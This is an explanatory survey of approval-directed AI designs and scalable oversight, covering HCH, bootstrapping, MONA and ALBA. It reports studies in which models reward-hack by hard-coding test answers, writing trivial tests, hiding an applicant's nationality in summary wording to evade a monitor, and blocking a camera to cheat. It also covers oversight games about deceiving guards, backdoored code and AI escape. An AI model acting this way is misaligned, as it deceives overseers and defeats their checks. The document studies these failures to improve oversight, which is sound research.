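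In a second experiment, a model had to remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide the application using the rewritten text. The experimenters had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary learner encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained one step at a time didn't do this, except when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval must depend on whether a step *seems* good to the overseer, and not on how it turns out. This complicates Christiano's suggestion that Hugh could use hindsight, because once Hugh has seen the outcome of a manipulative plan, he may be rating its success.

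The method has a drawback that one would expect from Christiano's limit. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that it could produce anything like the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. They also found that it did not protect against cheating in a single step, such as writing code with the expected answers hard-coded.

### Actions that fool Hugh

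Probably the most serious objection to the 2014 proposal comes from the single-step case. Suppose a computer with unlimited power simulates Hugh, shows him a description of every possible action, and records his rating of each. At least one description will manipulate him into approving. The search will find it because it selects only for a high rating.

Christiano replied that a search over single actions offers fewer opportunities for this than a search over long sequences, and that the harm comes from describing the action to Hugh, not from carrying it out. Ideally, Hugh would also be smarter than the process that proposes actions, a condition Christiano later tried to meet through amplification. He conceded that even a simple process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches far enough. In the follow-up on Arbital, he wrote that a system trained on people's ratings would choose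 actions that distort human judgment merely by being viewed, and that some AI safety researchers considered this a deal-breaker.

These replies reduce the problem but don't solve it. A short action can still be harmful, and Hugh has to look at the description before he can reject it.

### Goals inside the predictor

Arthur also has to predict Hugh, which may require a lot of planning. It might run a calculation because the result will improve its prediction. The part of Arthur that makes predictions would then be pursuing a goal, even though the agent as a whole only does what Hugh approves of.

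Christiano's answer was to apply the rule inside Arthur as well. Under internal approval-direction, Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate *running it* highly. If Hugh is coherent, Christiano argued, steps that he rates highly produce behaviour that he approves of, just as steps that maximize some quantity produce behaviour that maximizes it. This might even work better than maximizing Hugh's approval directly. A maximizer would take an action that Hugh overrates by mistake. Christiano wrote that such actions "don't lead to approval for approved reasons", and an internally approval-directed agent wouldn't search for them because Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

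Working out whether Hugh approves takes computation too, so the regress has to stop somewhere. Christiano noted that goal-directed programs also stop at low-level steps, such as moving data between registers, which they carry out because that is the next instruction, whatever larger purpose the programmer had. Above that level, he thought approval could sometimes be easier to learn. He had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice.

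The later post set out two standards for the decisions inside such an agent. Every internal decision could be chosen to raise the rating V(a) of the agent's final action a. Or each internal decision i could have its own rating function Vᵢ, so that Hugh in effect judges every step. Christiano preferred separate ratings where practical, but didn't think the single rating would be dangerous, because harmful actions would still score badly. He told a reader that his largest concern was whether approved behaviour at the lowest level would add up to approved behaviour at the highest, and he suspected it might do so less reliably than goal-directed behaviour does. Another reader couldn't see how the internal version avoided Hugh's errors instead of moving them down a level. Christiano's argument assumes that Hugh judges the internal steps better than the final action, which seems plausible for a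 few large steps but much less so for billions of tiny ones.

He later withdrew one part of the original argument. In 2014 he thought that "black-box" search, which tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, probably couldn't produce an approval-directed one, because there was little data on approval, the search gave no control over an agent's inner workings, and an agent that earned approval in tests might behave differently afterwards. He also considered this route to AI unlikely. In a note apparently written by 2016, he no longer agreed with the original section's conclusions and thought that people could probably build approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks through many small corrections. His priority was to handle that case or find out exactly what prevented it.

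Another note described training almost the whole system by gradient descent as most similar to learning from examples, the implementation he had trusted least. Making that implementation safe therefore became his most pressing need. The note does not answer his earlier point that good behaviour in tests may not last.

### Judging plans by present standards

Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, placed approval-directed agents in a series of attempts to prevent wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success. A reward learner has an incentive to alter the system that scores it. An "observation-utility" agent evaluates every plan with its current scoring function, which gives a low score to the plan of rewriting the function to give higher scores. Demski called the problem this solves "the easy problem of wireheading".

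The hard problem arises when the measure is a person, because an agent that wants to satisfy Hugh could manipulate him until he is easy to satisfy. Demski presented approval-direction as a similar approach to this problem, since it puts human judgment of individual actions inside the agent's process of choosing. Such an agent would judge each plan by the standards of Hugh as he is now, instead of maximizing the rating that a future Hugh will give. The present Hugh would object to a plan to brainwash him, even if he would praise it afterward. Christiano's procedure for learning from examples only partly fits this description, because it predicts ratings that Hugh enters later. It fits better with Christiano's suggestion of asking how Hugh would rate an action that *didn't* happen.

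Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, defended this move without relying on amplification, which Byrnes had never expected to work very well. Byrnes gave an example from human pride, in which Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh's reaction and is put off, even if he is sure the real Hugh would never find out. The plan looks bad to Alex because the imagined Hugh judges it before he acts. Byrnes attributed this to "Approval Reward", a hypothetical part of the brain's innate reward system that makes it pleasant to picture oneself as someone an admired person would approve of.

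The example is evidence that a capable mind can work this way at least some of the time, but it doesn't show that the motive is dependable. Byrnes acknowledged that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweighed that motive.

Byrnes left open two problems that Demski had also raised. The first is how the AI gets its imagined Hugh. A person considers several plans a second, and a useful AI might have to evaluate billions or trillions, so it needs a learned substitute for its overseer. The substitute's judgments may diverge from the real person's, and one reader saw no feedback that would correct them if they did. The second problem is competence, because the agent is limited by what its overseer understands, unlike an agent that plans freely. If an AI working on advanced nanotechnology considers an idea in terms that its overseer has never heard of, a faithful imitation of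 the overseer can't judge whether the idea is good.

Byrnes didn't know whether either problem could be solved. In an earlier discussion under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes expressed strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in a human-level AI, but had no proof that it couldn't.

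## Using the agent to strengthen its own overseer

An approval-directed agent is limited by what its overseer understands, so it needs a very capable overseer. On 21 December 2014, twenty days after proposing such agents, Christiano described a way to produce such an overseer, which he called bootstrapping. The overseer uses the agent as an assistant, which makes him a better overseer. This assumes that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one. The smarter agent can then oversee one that is smarter still. Christiano expected the process to continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, limited the agent's intelligence.

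### How the loop works

The approval rule needs almost no change. Arthur evaluates an action a by predicting what Hugh would say if, instead of taking a, Arthur asked him "How do you rate action a?" Nothing in the rule requires Hugh to work alone. While he considers his rating, he can put questions of his own to Arthur. Answering a question is also an action, so Arthur chooses each answer by predicting how Hugh would rate it, and Hugh could consult Arthur about that rating too. In symbols:

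R(a) = Hugh's rating of a when he can consult Arthur

Arthur's choice = the available action with the highest expected R(a)

Each line refers to the other, much as a recursive program calls itself. Together they define the whole chain of overseers before Arthur takes its first action, so nobody has to describe the later, smarter overseers separately. Nobody has to act out the chain either, because Arthur predicts just once what Hugh would say with Arthur's help.

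Arthur can learn to make that prediction from examples. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is a small chance that the program asks the real Hugh to rate it. If that chance is 1 in 100 and Arthur takes 200 actions a day, Hugh rates about two of them, and a model trained on his ratings supplies the rest. At first Arthur is a poor assistant and Hugh works almost unaided. As Arthur learns, the two together become a better overseer, and Arthur's next ratings come from that overseer. This design keeps adjusting a single Arthur, whereas ALBA, the explicit procedure of February 2016, trains separate generations of agents.

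### One question in three rounds

Suppose a supplier emails Hugh a forty-page contract, and the question is how he would rate signing it. He has an afternoon to decide.

In the first round, Arthur can do little more than find passages. Hugh asks it where the contract mentions prices, reads those pages himself, finds the prices fair and rates signing at 0.8. Arthur trains on this rating and many others, including Hugh's ratings of its answers to smaller questions. It learns to judge single clauses about as well as Hugh did when he spent an hour on each.

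When the same question comes up in the second round, Hugh asks Arthur to assess every clause, which takes a few minutes and leaves Hugh the afternoon to study how the clauses work together. He notices that one clause lets the supplier raise prices and another prevents him from leaving for three years. He rates signing now 0.3 and asking for a cap on price increases 0.8. After enough ratings like these, Arthur learns to look for clauses that are harmful only in combination.

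By the third round, Arthur finds the trap on its own. Hugh asks Arthur to check his reasoning and spends his time considering whether he needs this supplier at all. He rates signing at 0.3, asking for a cap at 0.7, and getting a competing quote first at 0.9.

Hugh has only an afternoon for each round, but he can start from work that previously took him the whole afternoon. The improvement depends on Arthur's answers being good enough to build on. If Arthur had wrongly called the three-year clause harmless in the second round, Hugh might have rated signing highly, and Arthur would have trained on the mistake.

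### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano described an idealized form of this loop in *Humans Consulting HCH*, which he posted on 29 January 2016 and republished in 2018. Hugh has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer if he had the same machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end:

HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to HCH

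HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH"; Yudkowsky had suggested a recursive acronym. Christiano considered HCH his best precise specification of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. Instead of the ideal conditions of indirect normativity, HCH gives an ordinary Hugh an ordinary amount of time and as many copies of himself as he needs.

Richard Kennaway, a reader of the 2018 version, asked how the recursion ends, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the copy in the machine will do the same. Another reader, Vaniver, agreed that an endless series of Hughs passing on the same question would never do any work. Other strategies do finish, such as answering a question directly if it is easy enough and otherwise splitting it into smaller ones. To prove a theorem, Hugh might see that lemmas A, B and C would be enough, and send each to a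 separate copy. The copy working on A might need three lemmas of its own, one of which may be simple enough to prove directly. Each copy then returns its proof to the one that asked for it. A copy can also report that it made no progress, or pass along the chain of earlier questions so that the copies don't keep repeating them.

A third reader, cousin_it, pointed out that many different machines could satisfy the definition. One might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. Hugh would then answer exactly as the machine predicts, so the imitation would be perfect. Christiano conceded that HCH has no unique definition unless every chain of questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. Similarly, the two lines of the 2014 loop are a complete rule, but they determine a single rating only if Hugh's consultations eventually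 stop.

Kennaway also doubted that dividing the work gained anything except speed, since the result would be the answer Hugh would have reached alone. That would be enough for Christiano's purposes. He later said that if all went well, one could think of HCH as a person thinking for a very long time, but that nobody knew whether it would.

cousin_it asked what a limited version could do, with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person to think. Such a tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, or about 1.1 billion days of work, which is roughly three million years. But no copy works for more than a day, and each knows only what its question contains. Christiano guessed that this tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and acknowledged that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent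 in calculus. The hypothesis in dispute became known as factored cognition, the idea that people can divide hard thinking into small pieces and complete each piece with little knowledge of the rest. Theorem-proving seems a favourable case, because a lemma is useful to somebody who doesn't know how its author found it. It is less clear that a person can pass on an understanding of calculus in the same way.

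Christiano's guess assumed that the copies could use pointers, a feature of the variant he called strong HCH. In the basic version, Hugh sends a question and receives an answer. In strong HCH, he can have an extended conversation with a copy, and his messages can refer to other conversations or long documents without reproducing them in full. A copy working on a lemma could then follow a reference to earlier work and read the part it needed. This eases the one-day limit, although each copy still has only a day to read.

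### From the ideal to something trainable

Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano defined versions that use a real learning algorithm. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCHᴾ. One way to approach it is in stages:

P₀ = a prediction of Hugh working alone

Pₙ = a prediction of Hugh when he can consult Pₙ₋₁

With perfect predictions, P₁ matches Hugh with one level of copies below him, P₂ matches Hugh with two levels, and so on toward HCH. Repeated amplification approaches the same limit. Rafael Harth noted in a comment that every stage needs its own training, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many stages. With imperfect predictions, errors can accumulate. If one answer in a million were wrong, the ten-level tree would contain about 1,100 wrong answers, and the result would depend on how often the copies above caught them.

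For a reinforcement learner A, max-HCHᴬ is the output A chooses when it maximizes the rating given by a Hugh who can consult max-HCHᴬ. This is close to the 2014 loop, in which Arthur looks for the action that the assisted Hugh would rate highest. A third version, HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, uses a prediction market.

The Arbital version of the post explains that A would probably produce better actions if it maximized the score that HCH itself would give, but that conventional methods can't train it to do this because nobody can obtain a score from HCH. Bootstrapping is practical because a real person using the current system can give scores, but the early scores come from an overseer with a weak assistant.

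None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. Christiano didn't know whether they would be as capable, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could be and the other two probably couldn't. He gave no reason, but a plausible one is that people can often recognize good answers they couldn't have produced, and only the reinforcement learner can search for such answers. That search also brings back the earlier worry about actions that fool Hugh. Christiano saw a similar tension in how careful Hugh should be, since ignoring advice he can't check makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect his interests.

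### Whether oversight climbs in small steps

The 2014 post stated its premise without evidence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to escape detection. Each language model played both roles and received a separate score for each on the Elo scale from chess. If the scores are E_G and E_H, the Guard wins with probability

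p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, which they used as a measure of general ability. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once further ability no longer helps. Results from a simple counting game fitted this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

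They then used four games that resemble oversight more closely:

| Game | What the Houdini does | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success of the best chain across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers, eliminating them one by one | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Houdini | 10.0% |
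| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a company | Guard | 9.4% |

The last column, which bears on bootstrapping, gives the estimated probability of overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the first Guard by going through intermediate models. Each model, once overseen, becomes the Guard for the next, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues multiplied the probabilities for the steps and looked for the best number of steps.

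Their formula shows when small steps help. Suppose the final system is 1,000 points above the first Guard, and ability counts equally for both sides. If the game gives a Guard a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, overseeing the final system directly succeeds 9 percent of the time, and a chain of five equal steps succeeds 62 percent of the time. If the game gives neither side an advantage, direct oversight succeeds 0.3 percent of the time and the five-step chain only 0.08 percent. Christiano's premise therefore requires both small steps and judging that is considerably easier than deceiving at equal ability. Without that advantage, the extra steps only add chances to fail.

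The four estimates are discouraging. The figure for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picks at random is right half the time. Success also fell as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from ability than the Guards did, but this is less worrying than it might seem. Abler Houdinis succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no harder to detect.

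These numbers are weak evidence about real training. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively rather than training them to, and a third model decided whether the AI in Wargames had escaped. They calculated the chains from single games without running one, so the estimates assume that failures at different links are independent. The study also varied which model acted as Guard but not how long the Guard could think, and Christiano relied on long deliberation to let a weak overseer judge a stronger agent.

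### Whether AI can judge research

If the chain goes far enough, somebody has to judge proposals for making the next system safe, and Hugh would want Arthur's help with that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether current models could provide such help. It used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

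Even the researchers' judgments were not very consistent. Before discussion, other researchers agreed with a given preference 53 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Agreement was 68 percent for judgments a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77 percent.

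The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. The others scored as low as about 41 percent and were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including some that ranked near the top in general ability. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten points, so many of the differences between models may be noise. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, which fits Christiano's premise about long deliberation, but no other model improved consistently. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals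 answered the same question.

The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. They had about six minutes for each proposal before discussion, and a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test also left out the combination Christiano had in mind, a person using a model to judge better than either could alone. The result seems to be evidence against letting a model choose safety research, but only weak evidence against letting it assist.

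### A chain that begins with an imperfect judge

Google DeepMind's researchers suggested a similar chain in their 2025 plan for making advanced AI safe. In one arrangement they considered, two copies of a model show a judge the flaws in each other's answers. If the judge is also an AI, its developers need a reason to trust it. The researchers suggested using the previous generation, already aligned, as the judge when aligning the next.

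A reader objected that no fully aligned model exists to begin the chain, so each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one that judged it, and probably less so. A defender of the plan replied that alignment could improve or worsen from one generation to the next. A more capable judge might be better at finding situations in which a model misbehaves, so developers could train that model's successor on a wider range of them. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, relies on a similar possibility in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* It hopes the first AIs people defer to will improve their own alignment and wisdom, in which case they needn't be perfect at the start.

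A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Let xₙ be the share of situations in which generation n behaves badly. Suppose developers and their AI judge remove a fraction r of the inherited faults before the next generation, and training introduces new faults in a share s of situations:

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − r)xₙ + s

If r is zero, every generation is worse than the last, as the objector expected. If r is one half and s is 1 percent, a first generation that misbehaves in 10 percent of situations is followed by generations that misbehave in 6, 4 and 3 percent, and the rate settles near 2 percent. The first generation's rate then makes little difference in the long run.

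However, this assumes that the judge is equally good at finding every kind of fault. A judge that doesn't recognize a fault in itself will probably miss it in its successor, and a judge working against its developers has a reason to leave it in place. For those faults, r may be close to zero, so the objection still applies to them.

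## Approval, imitation and short-term preferences compared in 2015

By 2015 Christiano had considered three kinds of agent that act on what a person wants done now. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner infers its user's near-term preferences and takes the action that best serves them. In a post on Arbital, Christiano called all three "act-based agents", a name he credited to Yudkowsky.

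None of these agents needs a description of a good future. "Near-term" describes what the preference is about, however long the user thinks about it. For example, a chess player's preference about the next move is near-term even if the player spends an hour deciding.

### One appointment, three designs

Suppose Hugh wants to meet three colleagues on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. If Arthur is an imitation learner, it predicts what Hugh would tell it to do. Hugh always arranges meetings by asking everyone when they are free, so Arthur asks all three colleagues, and they agree on a time after eleven messages.

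An approval-directed Arthur compares many actions, including some that would never occur to Hugh. It sees in the office calendar that all four are free only at three o'clock, and predicts that Hugh would rate proposing that time above asking his usual question. Hugh has to recognize that the idea is good, but he doesn't have to think of it himself. The same search can also find messages that only look good to him, so if he gives long apologies high ratings, Arthur will send them to his colleagues.

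If Arthur is a narrow value learner, it infers from Hugh's behaviour that he wants to meet on Tuesday and doesn't want to be a nuisance. It leaves out the apology because it isn't trying to earn a rating. But if Hugh usually meets people late in the day because his mornings are full, Arthur may wrongly conclude that he likes late meetings and propose half past five.

Of the three approaches, imitation limits Arthur's performance the most. If Arthur does something better than what Hugh would have told it to do, that counts as an imitation error, and further training will correct it. Arthur can work faster than Hugh and avoid his occasional slips, but it reproduces any mistake he makes regularly. Bootstrapping can raise the limit by giving Arthur a better-assisted Hugh to imitate.

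Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this contrast in an appendix to *MONA*. Let π be the person's policy, and let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and the person then carries on as usual. The two agents choose as follows:

imitation: a = π(s)

approval: a = the action with the highest Q(s, a)

If Hugh's usual question has a Q of 5 and proposing three o'clock has a Q of 7, the imitator can expect 5 and the approval-trained agent at least 7. Because the approval-trained agent never chooses an action with a lower Q than the person's own, its expected total reward is never lower than the person's. The proof assumes that the overseer knows Q exactly. The result also concerns measured reward, which may differ from what Hugh wants.

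All three designs have only as much foresight as their user. Christiano considered this their main drawback, though he also thought it partly explained why they were safe. Besides bootstrapping, he suggested letting users delegate decisions to people they trust. He meant the arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

Christiano was less sure where near-term preferences end. A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for a research team and live a fulfilling life. Christiano didn't know where along this range errors become dangerous.

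### The case against learning long-term goals first

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, compares the narrow approach with ambitious value learning, which is much more demanding. An ambitious value learner works out what a person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it without that person. If it managed Hugh's diary, it might decide that the meeting, and perhaps his whole job, was a poor use of his life, and plan his months accordingly.

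Christiano thought the ambitious approach was much harder. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. He also doubted there is always a single fact about what a person wants. The learner would also have to extend those answers to unforeseen technologies and to questions about which creatures matter.

Christiano acknowledged an obvious weakness in the narrow approach. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. He replied that people already have near-term goals that leave room for great ingenuity, such as gaining resources, understanding their own values and keeping control of their AI systems. An agent could pursue these goals without limiting its ingenuity and leave Hugh to decide later how to use the resources. It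 could also help him avoid errors while he deliberated about his long-term values. This seems a good reason to start with narrow preferences, but the agent still has to learn what Hugh means by "control" well enough to apply it in situations he hasn't foreseen.

Christiano had earlier argued that the designer of an approval-directed agent doesn't need to settle decision theory. In *Abstract approval-direction* on Arbital, he extended this argument to the questions of how to represent values and how to handle infinite quantities and tiny probabilities. He concluded that a proof that a system maximizes Hugh's considered approval would be about as reassuring as a proof that it maximizes the right utility function.

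Either proof would leave the hard problems of defining the user and what counts as reflection, and of building a powerful optimizer safely. Christiano thought these problems were equally serious for both kinds of agent, and that better theories of rational agency would do little to solve them. For training, he wanted real people to do the reflecting, perhaps over a week with the help of existing AI systems. He didn't know whether they would then be informed enough to judge the agent's decisions.

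Many researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than policies, because evidence about what people want is plentiful and ratings of an AI's actions are scarce. Christiano replied that an approval-directed agent can learn goals too. A person who had to please alien overseers, for example, might watch them, infer what they were trying to do and help them do it. A few ratings would be enough to confirm that the aliens approved of being helped. If pursuing the inferred goal meant doing something the aliens would clearly object to, the person could choose not to do it. Approval would be a standard for judging and improving the method of inference.

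This convincingly answers the claim that approval-direction wastes evidence about goals. It is less convincing about safety, because a few ratings may not show where the inferred goal differs from the overseer's judgment.

### Whether a rough idea of people is enough

Christiano expected act-based agents to tolerate large errors. Even an agent with a very vague understanding of people could predict that Hugh would not approve of an action that killed him, that he would not order it, and that it would serve none of his near-term preferences. Christiano pictured the right interpretation of human preferences at the centre of a wide crater. An agent that landed anywhere in the crater would ask Hugh what to do and avoid manipulating him, which would eventually lead it to the centre.

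In a comment under the post, Christiano reported an objection from Yudkowsky. A system that learns to predict people might adopt a general rule, such as "people take and approve of actions that maximize expected utility". It would then have to work out which utility function, probabilities and decision theory people use, and it might get these wrong. Using this rule, the system could predict everyday behaviour well and still recommend killing the users in an unfamiliar situation.

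Christiano was unimpressed. A person would find this prediction comically bad, and he thought a good predictor should at least be uncertain about it. He recognized that the answer depended on how much the prediction seems comical only because people are good at predicting other people.

Another commenter, Ryan Carey, pointed out that how the agent uses its predictions matters. If it samples from the range of things people actually do, actions close to those are probably acceptable, but if it searches for the best action according to its own model, it may find an extreme one that the model misjudges. Christiano's argument therefore seems stronger for imitation than for approval.

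In December 2015, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to locate their disagreement by discussing a "genie". In Bostrom's terminology, as Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* explains, this is an AI that carries out short-term goals its users identify. Christiano imagined a genie that behaves safely while people answer its questions, then replaced most of their answers with predictions. He made two claims about the result:

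- The weak claim was that it fails catastrophically only if a prediction is inaccurate or the original genie would have failed too.
- The strong claim was that, if the people behave sensibly, any such prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong.

Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weak claim, with some caveats, but asked to whom the error would be obvious. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth contains white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. The person finds this absurd, but it was a reasonable prediction given what the AI had observed.

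Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose Hugh raises a vital objection in about one round out of 100, at random. A predictor that always gives his likeliest response will be right 99 percent of the time and will never object. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the real Hugh would almost certainly object at least once:

chance that Hugh never objects = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

The predictor could avoid this failure by drawing each response at random according to its probability. That wouldn't help with the barrels, because the AI has no evidence that the tenth barrel is different.

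Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to do research. Christiano wanted agents to learn almost everything, including which side effects to avoid. If a user said to paint all the cars pink, the agent would treat this as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and the user would reject plans that did great damage along the way. On Arbital, he described the question of which lessons would be hard to learn as empirical. Yudkowsky worried mainly that nobody could test the answer before a failure became fatal. A simple system might learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems were the same as its training problems. He did not oppose trying both approaches in parallel.

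The dispute depends on what kinds of errors a predictor makes in situations unlike its training, and whether its developers can find them in time. Christiano seems right that killing the user is an easy case. Yudkowsky's barrels example is a stronger objection where the harm is less obvious, or where people could recognize it only by using information the AI lacks.

### Training for one step at a time

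Farquhar and colleagues came closest to testing these ideas experimentally with MONA, the method of rewarding each step separately, which they published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their experiments test whether short-sighted training prevents harmful plans, but not whether a learned model of people would rule out harmful actions in new situations.

The two experiments with language models used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. In one, the model wrote its own tests, and ordinary reinforcement learning led to blatant cheating after about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA used the programming language's sorting function.

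In the loan experiment, where nationality always indicated the right decision, an applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA model scored close to this limit. The ordinary learner exceeded it, and its decisions became much worse when the experimenters changed only the nationality on the application. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality, but in one run the team accidentally rewarded them instead. The ordinary learner still hid nationality in the wording of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues thought the model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training. If so, a model can learn to encode its reasoning without pressure from a monitor.

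The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. Its designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents that looked only one step ahead didn't learn to cheat, but cheating became more common as the experimenters lengthened the planning horizon. MONA also retrained an agent that initially always cheated. The approval in these experiments came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

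MONA earned less measured reward than ordinary learning in all three environments, but ordinary learning got its extra reward from behaviour the designers didn't want. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about MONA's more important drawback, the loss of good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could probably still detect and correct cheating. They also noted that MONA removes the incentive to learn a harmful plan but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't follow one.

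How much performance an agent loses depends on how its overseer decides what to approve. The most restrictive overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which is close to imitation. A less restrictive overseer estimates how useful the step will be to the agent. If the overseer waits for the real outcome and rates that, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

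In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test what happens when the approval itself is learned. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The first two rows below come from data released with the original experiments, and the last row is Heath's best run with learned approval.

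| Training | Intended behaviour | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA with learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task may not be competent enough to cheat. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations once. The short training may explain much of the poor performance, so it is unclear how much the learned approval contributed.

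## ALBA, the explicit procedure of February 2016

In ALBA, Christiano replaced the single Arthur of the 2014 bootstrapping loop with a series of separate agents, each of which helps train the next. ALBA was the first version explicit enough to write as a program, and Christiano later published an implementation.

### The algorithm

ALBA uses two kinds of system. An A agent makes single decisions quickly. A B system is slower and more capable, because it consists of an A agent that runs for a long time and keeps its work in an external memory. Each B system rates the decisions of the next A agent. The first overseer, B⁰, is a human. In outline:

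```
choose capability limits c¹ < c² < … < cᴺ
choose p, the chance that an episode receives a rating
B⁰ = the human

for n = 1, 2, …, N:
    Aⁿ = a reinforcement learner limited to capability cⁿ
    repeat for many separate episodes:
        show Aⁿ a situation x
        let Aⁿ choose an action a
        with probability p:
            ask Bⁿ⁻¹ to rate a in situation x, from 0 to 1
            give Aⁿ that rating as its reward
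        update Aⁿ
    Bⁿ = Aⁿ, run for a long time as controller of an external memory

return Aᴺ
```

The final agent runs as fast as any other agent trained with the same learning algorithm and differs only in the source of its rewards. In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) described the scheme as bootstrapping reward functions and named producing the reward function as the key challenge. In the slides, the human expert works with the current agent at every level and thinks for longer. In the 2016 version, Hugh rates only the first agent directly, and his influence on later agents depends on what the first one learned from him.

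### One rating, two levels

Suppose A² answers email for Hugh's shop. A customer wants to return a lamp, and A² drafts a refusal. The program happens to pick this reply for rating, which sets off the following steps:

1. B¹ receives the query "How good is this reply, from 0 to 1?" along with references to the customer's message, the draft and the shop's refund terms.
2. B¹ calls A¹, which sees the query and chooses to ask when the lamp arrived.
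3. A fresh call to A¹ opens the message and answers "3 March". Other calls establish that the customer wrote on 20 March and that the shop accepts returns for thirty days.
4. Another call receives these three facts and answers that the customer is entitled to a refund.
5. A final call rates the refusal at 0.1, and A² trains on that number.

Each call to A¹ is also an episode in which A¹ makes a single decision. If A¹ is still training, the program may pick one of those decisions for rating too, such as the comparison of dates in step 4. Hugh then sees the question, the three facts and the answer, and gives the answer a 1 without having to read the email or judge the refusal.

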